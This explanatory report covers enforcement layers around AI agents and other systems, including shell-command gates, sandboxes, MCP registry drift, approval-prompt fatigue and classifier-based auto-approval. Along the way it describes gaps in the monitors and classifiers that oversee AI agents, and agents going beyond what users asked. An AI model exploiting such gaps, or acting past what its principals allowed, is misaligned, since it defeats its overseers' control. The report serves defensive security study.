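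Researchers tested three defenses. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Combining each risky pair into a single tool worked much better, and with all three defenses the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still manage to act within that gap.

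The defenses together also cut the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight runs to five, which could be chance. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may include only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web-browsing agents. Within a single step, the page may change after the agent chooses a target but before it clicks, so the same click does something else. Rashidi describes a related flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let the agent run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

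### What the remedies break

The most direct remedy is to interpret the message only once, or to pass on a version that both systems are likely to interpret the same way. Akhavani and colleagues built a normalizer that sits in front of the WAF and parses each multipart request strictly by the published standards. It then forwards a clean copy built from the parsed parts, or rejects the request if it can't build one. They tested it on 63 of their multipart discrepancies, drawn from all 12 classes. The normalizer rejected 55 and rewrote eight, all of which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked.

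The normalizer rejected none of the valid multipart messages that the researchers took from the test suites of three software projects. But old or badly written programs also send real websites messages that the application may accept but a strict parser will reject. Akhavani and colleagues didn't measure how many such messages the normalizer would block. The normalizer also doesn't handle JSON or XML yet.

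Li's remedy for coding agents, ShellPlan, runs commands without a shell. It turns a command into a structured plan, checks the plan and then starts the programs directly from it. ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 test attacks. This result also depended on rules for each program's arguments. A prototype without those rules still allowed 32 of the 55 cases described above, even though it used a single interpretation of each command. Li's reviews also found eight security flaws in one early version and six in the next.

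How much ShellPlan interferes with ordinary work depends heavily on the model. Ten models together completed 93 of 100 ordinary tasks without a gate and 74 with ShellPlan, although the test deliberately included 40 tasks that called for shell features ShellPlan refuses. The six frontier models dropped only from 60 of 60 to 56, because they usually found another way to do the job after a refusal. The four smaller models dropped from 33 of 40 to 18.

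Li also tried ShellPlan on commands from recorded coding sessions. It accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one set and none of 108 in another, because every command in the second set began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Adding support for this could make a large difference, but until then ShellPlan would be useless for an agent that starts every command this way.

A gate can also keep the shell and refuse whatever it can't interpret with confidence. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and a few simple connectors. It treats anything more complicated as one command, so a rule that allows a harmless part doesn't approve the whole script. In Li's tests, Codex held up 37 of 161 harmless read-only commands, and ShellPlan held up 12. Codex wrongly allowed two of 316 commands that were not read-only, and ShellPlan allowed none.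 Under the same policy, the gates that held up fewer than 4 percent of the harmless commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316.

Replacing text with structured arguments leaves less to interpret. Anthropic suggests blocking general download commands and giving the agent a dedicated tool for fetching web pages, with a rule about which domains it may visit. The agent then loses any abilities of the download commands that the new tool lacks, and someone has to build a tool for each kind of job. A gate can still check the wrong field, as in the NOMOS rule that checked "recipient" when the tool used "recipients".

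The remaining option is to check at the resource itself, when a program tries to open a file or send data. The operating system does this in a sandbox, and its limits apply regardless of what the command does, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in all 116 cases where Li tested it without allow rules. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they likewise confirm that its path still leads to the approved location. For browser agents, Rashidi describes a system that checks the network request instead of the click, since a change to a website's data has to reach the server through a request.

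A read-only sandbox also stops every legitimate change, so an agent that writes code needs a looser one. When Li allowed Codex to write in the project folder, the sandbox still protected the project's version-control data in all eight tests, but it permitted all 20 tested changes to ordinary project files, as it was configured to do. The operating system can check which file a program is trying to delete, but it has no record of whether the user asked for the deletion. A rule that depends on the user's request has to run earlier, at the tool call, where the gate must again rely on its own interpretation of the command.

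## Policies that fall out of date

An enforcement layer can pass every test when it goes live and be wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed it. Policy drift happens when the system, the threats, the staff or the company's intentions change and the rules stay the same. It also happens when people add small exceptions to the rules that nobody reviews. The enforcement layer can't detect drift because it only checks requests against the policy, not whether the policy still suits the company.

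### How exceptions pile up

Suppose a company grants 20 temporary exceptions a month, such as firewall openings for contractors, and its administrators remove 60 percent of them on time. If nobody removes the other eight later, 8 × 12 = 96 exceptions remain after a year. If administrators also remove a tenth of the leftovers each month, the number remaining after n months is 80(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 57 after a year and never exceeds 80. Removing 90 percent on time would work better in the first year, leaving 24 exceptions even without later clean-up.

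Administrators of real networks also add more than they remove. In *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011) studied five years of saved configurations from two American universities. Administrators at Georgia Tech added about 250,000 lines to the configurations of 365 firewalls and deleted about 119,000. Those at the University of Wisconsin added about 193,000 lines to the configurations of 325 firewalls and deleted about 74,000. The number of access-control lines in Georgia Tech's firewalls grew sixfold.

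Much of this growth was legitimate. Wisconsin installed around 260 firewalls during the study, and each one needed rules. The counts also don't show how many lines were no longer needed. When Georgia Tech removed several subnets around January 2008, hundreds of access-control lines became obsolete, and the operators deleted them from the core routers. But a contractor's departure is much easier to overlook than a major network change like this one.

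Outdated rules accumulate when nobody purges them. Nelson and colleagues used Margrave to analyze a company firewall and found that 900 of its 1,108 rules never applied to any packet. An unused rule does nothing while an earlier rule covers its traffic. If an administrator later deletes the earlier rule, the unused one takes effect again, possibly years after anyone last thought about it.

### Fixing a refusal by granting too much

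Many exceptions start with a complaint from someone who can't open a file they need. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied 486 such cases. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of the cases, often because they misunderstood the cause and proceeded by trial and error. The share may be lower for routine complaints, since the cases came from online discussions, where people tend to post problems they couldn't solve alone.

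Shen and colleagues give an example based on a real case. Alice, a volunteer, needs to read the 2021 applications on a web server, but only staff can open that folder. The safe fix is a new rule that lets her read only that folder. It's quicker to let her read the applications from every year, or to add her to the staff group, which also gives her access to everything else staff can open. Any of these changes lets Alice do her work, and she has no reason to complain about the extra access. In the forum discussion of the real case, the most popular answer was to turn off the web server's access control completely.

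Users report permissions that are too narrow but rarely ones that are too broad. An administrator who makes both mistakes equally often will therefore end up with a policy that is too permissive, because they will mostly hear about and fix the narrow permissions.

Shen and colleagues built a tool, also called Multiview, that tries different configuration changes and shows what else each would allow. They tested it with 11 professionals and nine graduate students on five real problems. With it, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44 to 2 percent, and diagnosis took 62 percent less time. The test was small and the tool's designers chose the problems, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. The administrator still has to choose the change, which requires knowing whether Alice should see last year's applications.

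A company can also look for bad policy changes after they take effect. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* describes P-DIFF, which infers a system's policy from its access logs. It groups past requests by attributes such as user, folder and request type, and keeps a timeline of whether the system allowed or refused each group. If a server starts to allow uploads to a folder that it used to refuse, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to check whether the change was intended.

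P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 changes across five systems and raised 12 false alarms. The researchers had no record of real changes for four of the systems, so they generated random changes and rewrote the answers in the logs to match. The fifth system was Wikipedia, which publishes the history of its page protections. P-DIFF detected all 25 real changes there without a false alarm.

Most of the changes P-DIFF missed affected rarely used resources, for which it had too few log entries to learn from. If an administrator adds Alice to the staff group, the log shows nothing unusual until she opens something she shouldn't. P-DIFF also looks for changes in access decisions, so it misses drift in which the decisions stay the same but the circumstances change, such as when an employee leaves and their account keeps working.

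### Permissions nobody uses

Current figures on leftover access come mostly from companies that sell tools for finding it. Tenable reports that 49 percent of identities with critically excessive permissions are dormant. An identity is any account belonging to a person, a program or an AI agent. Tenable also found that 65 percent of organizations had cloud credentials that were unused or that nobody had replaced.

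Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reports that only about 8 percent of identities use sensitive permissions, such as the power to delete data. The title claims more than this figure supports, because the figure counts identities rather than permissions. An account that uses only one of its 50 sensitive permissions would presumably still count toward the 8 percent.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS user accounts with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. Datadog's data may overstate the problem, but a constant bias wouldn't produce a rise. The figure only measures the age of the keys, though, and some of the old ones are probably in daily use.

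### A signing key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group it links to China. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

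To open a mailbox, a user's software presents a token, a digital pass that Microsoft's identity system signs with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature. Anyone who has a signing key can forge tokens, and Storm-0558 had one that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Companies limit this danger by rotating keys, which means regularly replacing each key and no longer accepting the old one. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts and intended to do the same for its older consumer system, where staff still rotated keys by hand, and infrequently. It planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. Also in 2021, manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for old keys that would have prompted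 staff to resume, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

Even so, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. But the company hadn't adequately updated the software libraries that check tokens, so some applications, including mail, accepted a key from either system. This was also policy drift. Accepting any key on the list is safe while the list contains only business keys, but the code still did so after the list included consumer keys.

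The hackers also needed the key, and Microsoft doesn't know how they got it, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized it had found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion. The State Department discovered it through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license.

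The Cyber Safety Review Board concludes that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it and set up alerts for old keys. An alert alone would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Rotation wouldn't have closed the route the hackers used to get the key, so they might have stolen a newer one. But Microsoft suspects, without specific evidence, that the theft is connected with a 2021 break-in. If so, regular rotation would have made the stolen key useless long before the attack. The Board also finds that the attack would not have reached the State Department or any other business customer if the mail service had rejected consumer keys.

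The Board calls the decision to stop rotation troubling, but it's easy to see how it happened. Customers saw the outage at once, while an old key caused no trouble until someone stole it.

### How gates for AI agents age

A gate for an AI agent probably goes out of date faster than a campus firewall, because the agent's tools change often and many belong to other companies. Agents commonly reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers list their MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools, in a public registry.

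In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in that registry that had published more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers had changed their description, which can be as harmless as correcting a typo. However, 370 servers kept their name and moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

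The rate looks much lower over a shorter period. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9 percent of server records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3 percent of descriptions did. Bharti counted all servers, including those that never published a second version, while Kraishan excluded them and looked at up to 11 months of history.

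A gate's author needs to know about changes to tools and the arguments they take, but the registry doesn't record these. *ProbeID* (2026) tested tools directly by sending the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' answers changed, though every server reported the same version number throughout. An unchanged version number is therefore no evidence that a tool's behavior is unchanged. A changed answer isn't necessarily a fault, because one of the seven tools reports current conditions and its answers should change.

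A tool update can disable a rule that nobody has edited. If a developer renames an argument, a rule that checks the old name may do nothing, like the "recipient" rule in the NOMOS tests. An update can also change the tool's description, which the agent's software passes to the model. The new wording can lead the agent to propose different calls, and the person who approved the server read only the old wording. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions for the model in any of 14,353 servers, though it would miss disguised ones.

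New tools are a problem for any gate that allows whatever no rule forbids, as the bank's later services were for its deposit gate. A rule that permits every tool on a server has the same weakness, since it also covers tools the owner adds later. If the gate refuses by default, a new tool won't work until someone writes a rule for it. Like an administrator with a complaining user, that person may well permit too much.

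Replacing the model changes the requests that reach the gate. A gate tuned on one model may wrongly block the different commands that another uses to do the same work. A more capable model may also get through a gap that the old one never tried. The old model's behavior is then a poor guide to how well the gate works.

Saved approvals that don't expire also become outdated, like temporary exceptions that nobody has planned to remove. Many coding agents let users approve a command once and tell the agent not to ask again. A developer who does this for the command that runs a project's tests has seen only today's test files, but the approval also covers whatever those files contain in six months, including code that the agent or a stranger has added.

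### Expiry dates

If code enforces an exception's expiry date, the exception ends unless someone renews it. In the example of the 20 monthly exceptions, this would eliminate the 96 leftovers, provided people didn't renew them out of habit.

Expiry dates also remove some exceptions that are still needed. Work then stops, users complain, and an administrator in a hurry may replace a narrow exception with a broad one. Microsoft's case was more serious, because an outage during key rotation led it to stop rotating keys. A company that wants to keep its expiry dates therefore has to avoid disruption during renewal, by warning the owner in advance and introducing a new key before withdrawing the old one.

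Reviewing an agent's tools when they change often works better than reviewing them on a set date. Kraishan recommends that the user's software record a server's host and a fingerprint of its package at first use, and alert the user if either changes. He also wants the registry to require renewed consent when a server moves to another host. Approval of the developer's test command could likewise lapse whenever the test files change, although on an active project the developer might then have to approve it several times a day.

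Bharti recommends checking a description again as soon as its fingerprint changes, and sweeping the whole registry periodically. Checking only the 5 percent of servers that changed most in the past catches only about 20 percent of the known servers whose descriptions change next, because few servers have any history of changes to rank them by. This ranking also can't prioritize new servers, since they have no history.

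Checking changed descriptions should be little work for one company. Across the registry, about two descriptions per 1,000 changed each day, so a company that uses 20 typical servers would have one to check roughly every 25 days. But a fingerprint of the registry's short description stays the same when a remote service changes its behavior, so the company would also need to fingerprint the live tool definitions and, for important tools, repeat test calls as *ProbeID* did.

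### Removing what the logs show as unused

Log-based pruning withdraws permissions that nobody has used for a set period. It requires no knowledge of why someone granted them, and it reduces what a thief can do with a stolen account. But in most logs, a permission that someone needs once a year looks the same as one that nobody needs.

Suppose people need a permission at random times, on average once every T days. The chance that nobody uses it during a period of w days is e^(−w/T). If they need it about once a year, a review of the past 90 days has a 78 percent chance of finding no use, and a review of the past year still has a 37 percent chance. Use is easier to detect when a task has a fixed date. For example, a permission for filing an annual tax return will always show up in 13 months of logs.

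Pruning is therefore most likely to remove permissions for emergencies, such as restoring a database from a backup or shutting down a misbehaving agent. The missing permission delays the response, and someone who discovers it at night, with the system down, will probably ask for full administrator access and get it. That access may then outlast the emergency. In their work on P-DIFF, Xiang and colleagues also found that people used private resources less often than public ones, in a few extreme cases only once a month, so the logs contain the least evidence about some of the most sensitive permissions.

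A company can reduce this risk by suspending a permission before deleting it, so that its owner can quickly get back only that permission. It can also keep a short list of emergency permissions that are exempt from pruning, each with a named owner who tests it occasionally. Each test creates a log entry and shows whether the permission still works.

Pruning an account that has been dormant for a year is safer than pruning a single idle permission on an active account, because the dormant account's owner has probably left. Pruning doesn't help with permissions that people use but shouldn't have. If Alice reads the staff files every week, the log will make her access look necessary.

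### Tests that run after every change

A team can also keep a set of requests with known correct answers and send them to the gate at regular intervals and after every change to the rules, the tools or the model. The set should include both requests that the gate must refuse and requests that it must allow, which would reveal whether someone had removed an emergency permission by mistake. At Microsoft, a test that tried to open a business mailbox with a token signed by a consumer key would have exposed the error in the mail service, and a test with a key past its retirement date would have failed from 2021 onward.

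However, someone has to think of each test. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes how a government website leaked confidential gun permit data in 2022. The site restricted access to a workbook but not to its individual sheets, which gave access to the underlying data. A test to confirm that strangers couldn't open the workbook would have passed and missed the leak.

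Tests go out of date along with the policy. Suppose the shop with the refund agent has a test that passes only if the gate lets John pay a $320 refund. When John moves to another department, the rule that names him becomes wrong, but the test still passes. If an administrator then removes John from the rule, the test fails, and a colleague who trusts the test may put him back.

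## Blocks that people override

Some enforcement layers use soft blocks, which are warnings that the user can dismiss, rather than hard blocks, which are refusals that the user cannot override. A soft block can apply the right rule to the right action and still fail because the user dismisses the warning.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London arm set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, each reconstructed what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024).

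The trader was selling all the stocks in an index at once. The order system had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit cost about $7,684, so the system created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

The trader then checked the field that normally shows the order's value, which is the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

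At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 alerts, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft ones. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the rest would have taken another 39 screens. The trader didn't scroll down and clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". The most useful alert, for a soft limit of $100 million on the whole order, was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because the price was missing.

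After the long list, a second, short pop-up correctly gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", so the length of the list does not explain the whole failure.

### What stopped and what got through

The regulators' figures describe different stages of the same order:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader enters the order | 349 | $444 billion |
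| Hard blocks in the order system cancel some | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest go to CitiSmart, the automated trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart rejects some on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest go to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls in CitiSmart suspend some during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remain free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA said in a press release that controls blocked $255 billion, the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. CitiSmart rejected the $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not because of the size of the orders. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the amount Citigroup sold, so the last row may exclude shares already sold, though the FCA doesn't say so.

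The algorithm was designed to sell each stock gradually over the day, in proportion to its usual trading volume. In just under 14 minutes, it sold $1.4 billion of stock and partly filled 283 of the 284 orders, so most of the suspended orders had already been partly filled. An index of European stocks fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The slow pace, which was meant to get a good price, probably prevented a much larger loss.

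The trader discovered the mistake by chance. At 9:07, while checking that a colleague had recorded the client's side of the deal, the trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

### The faults in Citigroup's controls

The soft blocks stopped none of the order. The hard blocks stopped more than half of it by value, but they had gaps.

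Most importantly, London had no hard block on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concludes that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident.

London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so the limit let most of them through. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. Under that limit, the 291 orders that got through could have totaled at most $73 billion, and probably far less.

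Another hard block refused any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume. It would have stopped every order in the basket, but it covered only orders sent straight to the exchanges, not those sent through CitiSmart. Citigroup had also let one control go out of date. CitiSmart suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far, and in March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent because of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident.

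Two teams should have noticed the sale while it was happening. According to the PRA, one team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The other team was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each. It was busy calling trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling.

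Citigroup tested the controls in each system separately but never followed a trade through all of them. Sending an absurdly large order through a copy of the systems would have shown how much of the order reached the selling algorithm.

An internal audit in August 2020 had already found that nobody monitored how the company's traders in the region overrode soft blocks. That November, a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent an order with the wrong limits, which caused a small loss. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often. This is alert fatigue, in which people who see many warnings, most of them harmless, stop reading them.

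Traders at Citigroup could also override some of its hard limits by raising them. In a separate system that gives clients price quotes, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had limits that nobody needed to override. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the company lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on August 1, 2012.

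A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-sending servers and missed the eighth. On that server, certain orders activated an old function that no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have triggered an automatic limit almost at once.

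Knight instead relied on people watching a monitoring tool. The tool showed positions but not limits, sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight also had an automatic price limit, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

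Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old function. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble started, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight had checks before its order-sending software but too few on what the software sent out. A tighter limit would not have helped, because the software didn't check its orders against the limit. Both companies already used automatic limits elsewhere. Citigroup had its New York block, and Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

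### How people answer an agent's prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command that could do damage. The prompt is a soft block that the user can override by clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

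In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while a classifier model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. This is better evidence that users are careless than a high approval rate, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were harmless.

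The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers also did worse in long sessions, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

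The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Anthropic's customers do. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Developers who care about their files may well do better than 13.6 percent, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 43 percent of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed a program such as Python, which can do almost anything, and another 5 percent allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also avoid the prompts. One of them had permanently approved the command that starts another copy of the agent with no checks.

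*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

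People without a software background also tend to approve an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

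The group that set its own rules blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided every time blocked 60 percent. Members of the first group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the agent then asked about. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

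Some of those approvals may have been sensible. When the agent asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, all 31 people it asked said yes, and many users would welcome such a call. But 15 of 23 also let the agent read their bank transactions. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomized experiment.

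Software can also misinterpret approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

### What the vendors changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by handing most approvals to a second model. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's system, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and approved all but seven. The agent stopped to ask the user after three of the refusals, compared with the 720 times it would have asked without the reviewer. After the other four, it found a safer way to continue.

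In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Fixed permission rules still run before the classifier, but auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

These systems interrupt people less, but they replace a fixed rule ("always ask") with a model's judgment. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system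 to provide "deterministic guarantees".

Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending company secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks. But a model still has to recognize that an action belongs to the forbidden category, and the user can still override the refusal by running the command by hand or leaving auto mode.

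### Fewer, harder blocks

The best argument for hard blocks is that they don't depend on anyone's attention. Showing people fewer approval prompts helps, but probably not enough, since Anthropic's testers missed more than 80 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes that agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask before taking risky ones, and never perform certain others. Yan's results suggest that users won't put many actions in the "never" category themselves, so an employer or vendor would have to.

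However, a hard block has to allow the largest legitimate action, so it misses many smaller mistakes. Suppose a Citigroup trader wants to sell $500,000 of the same index and again types the amount in the wrong field. The order would come to about $3.8 billion, just under the new $4 billion limit. That limit caps the damage, but the company still needs the $100 million warning to work.

Hard blocks also cause more trouble when they are wrong. If a developer can't override a false block on one command, they may switch off every check to run it. OpenAI notes in a post about its code-reviewing agent that people bypass defenses that are slow or noisy. A hard block therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, that code can recognize reliably and that almost nobody needs, such as an agent deleting a company's backups.

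For cases in between, a company could require a second person to approve the override. The FCA defines a hard block as one that individual traders can't override, which would allow this. The second person might also click through, especially if requests are frequent, but a colleague who hadn't typed the order would have had no reason to expect the number 58 million. A system could also ask the trader to type the order's total value instead of clicking "OK". This would slow down routine trades, so it would make sense only for orders above a high threshold.

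Agents can also ask users to approve larger decisions, such as whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of proposed plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but the gap suggests that users read plans more carefully than requests. An agent can still depart from an approved plan, so a gate still has to check individual actions.

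## When the enforcement layer crashes, is switched off or is set up wrongly

An enforcement layer is itself a program that can have bugs or be set up wrongly. Even if its policy is right and nobody overrides its blocks, it does nothing useful while it is broken or disconnected. The best evidence comes from the detailed accounts that large internet companies publish of their outages. These mostly describe layers that refused harmless requests, because customers notice that at once. A layer that lets everything through causes no outage, so failures of that kind are probably underreported.

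### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors through its proxy software, and sells a web application firewall (WAF) that inspects the traffic. The WAF analyzes the part of each request that the proxy holds in memory. According to Cloudflare (2025), that part was limited to 128 KB of the request's body.

That week, the industry learned of a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Applications built with Next.js, a framework based on React, accept requests of up to 1 MB by default, so an attacker could presumably have hidden an attack beyond the part of the request that Cloudflare's web application firewall (WAF) inspected. Cloudflare began to raise the WAF's inspection limit to 1 MB, using a system that rolls changes out gradually.

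During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off using a different system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

The test tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the proxy run another set of rules. To disable the tool, the engineers used a kill switch, which quickly turns off a rule that causes trouble. They had used the kill switch before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, so the test rules never ran. But when the proxy then collected the results of all the rules, the skipped rule's action was still "execute", so it looked for the test rules' results. There were none, so the program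 stopped with an error, and the visitor got an error code instead of the website.

The errors began at 08:47 UTC and reached their full extent a minute later. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, and Cloudflare had restored service by 09:12. For those 25 minutes, nearly every request failed for customers who still used an older version of the proxy and had turned on Cloudflare's managed WAF rules. These customers account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Sites that used the old proxy without those rules stayed up.

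The bug had existed for years. Cloudflare's newer proxy didn't have it because it was written in Rust, a language that makes programmers deal with missing values. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, from the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), uses the kill switch to argue that every feature that makes a system more reliable also adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. The author is still a "huge fan" of kill switches, and Cloudflare's had shortened earlier incidents.

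### Three earlier outages

The newer proxy had crashed 17 days earlier, even though it is written in Rust. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the proxy contains a module that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The module reads a file that lists the traits its model uses, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to every server every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file, which normally listed about 60 traits, with duplicates and pushed it past a limit of 200. The proxy detected that the file was too long, but its programmers had not written code to handle that error, so the proxy crashed.

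The older proxy kept running and gave every request a score of zero. Customers who had rules to block bots therefore blocked many people.

For a while, the database produced a good file or a bad one depending on which of its machines answered, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This misled Cloudflare's engineers into suspecting an attack. The main disruption lasted about three hours by Prince's timeline, but two hours and ten minutes according to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan to prevent further outages.

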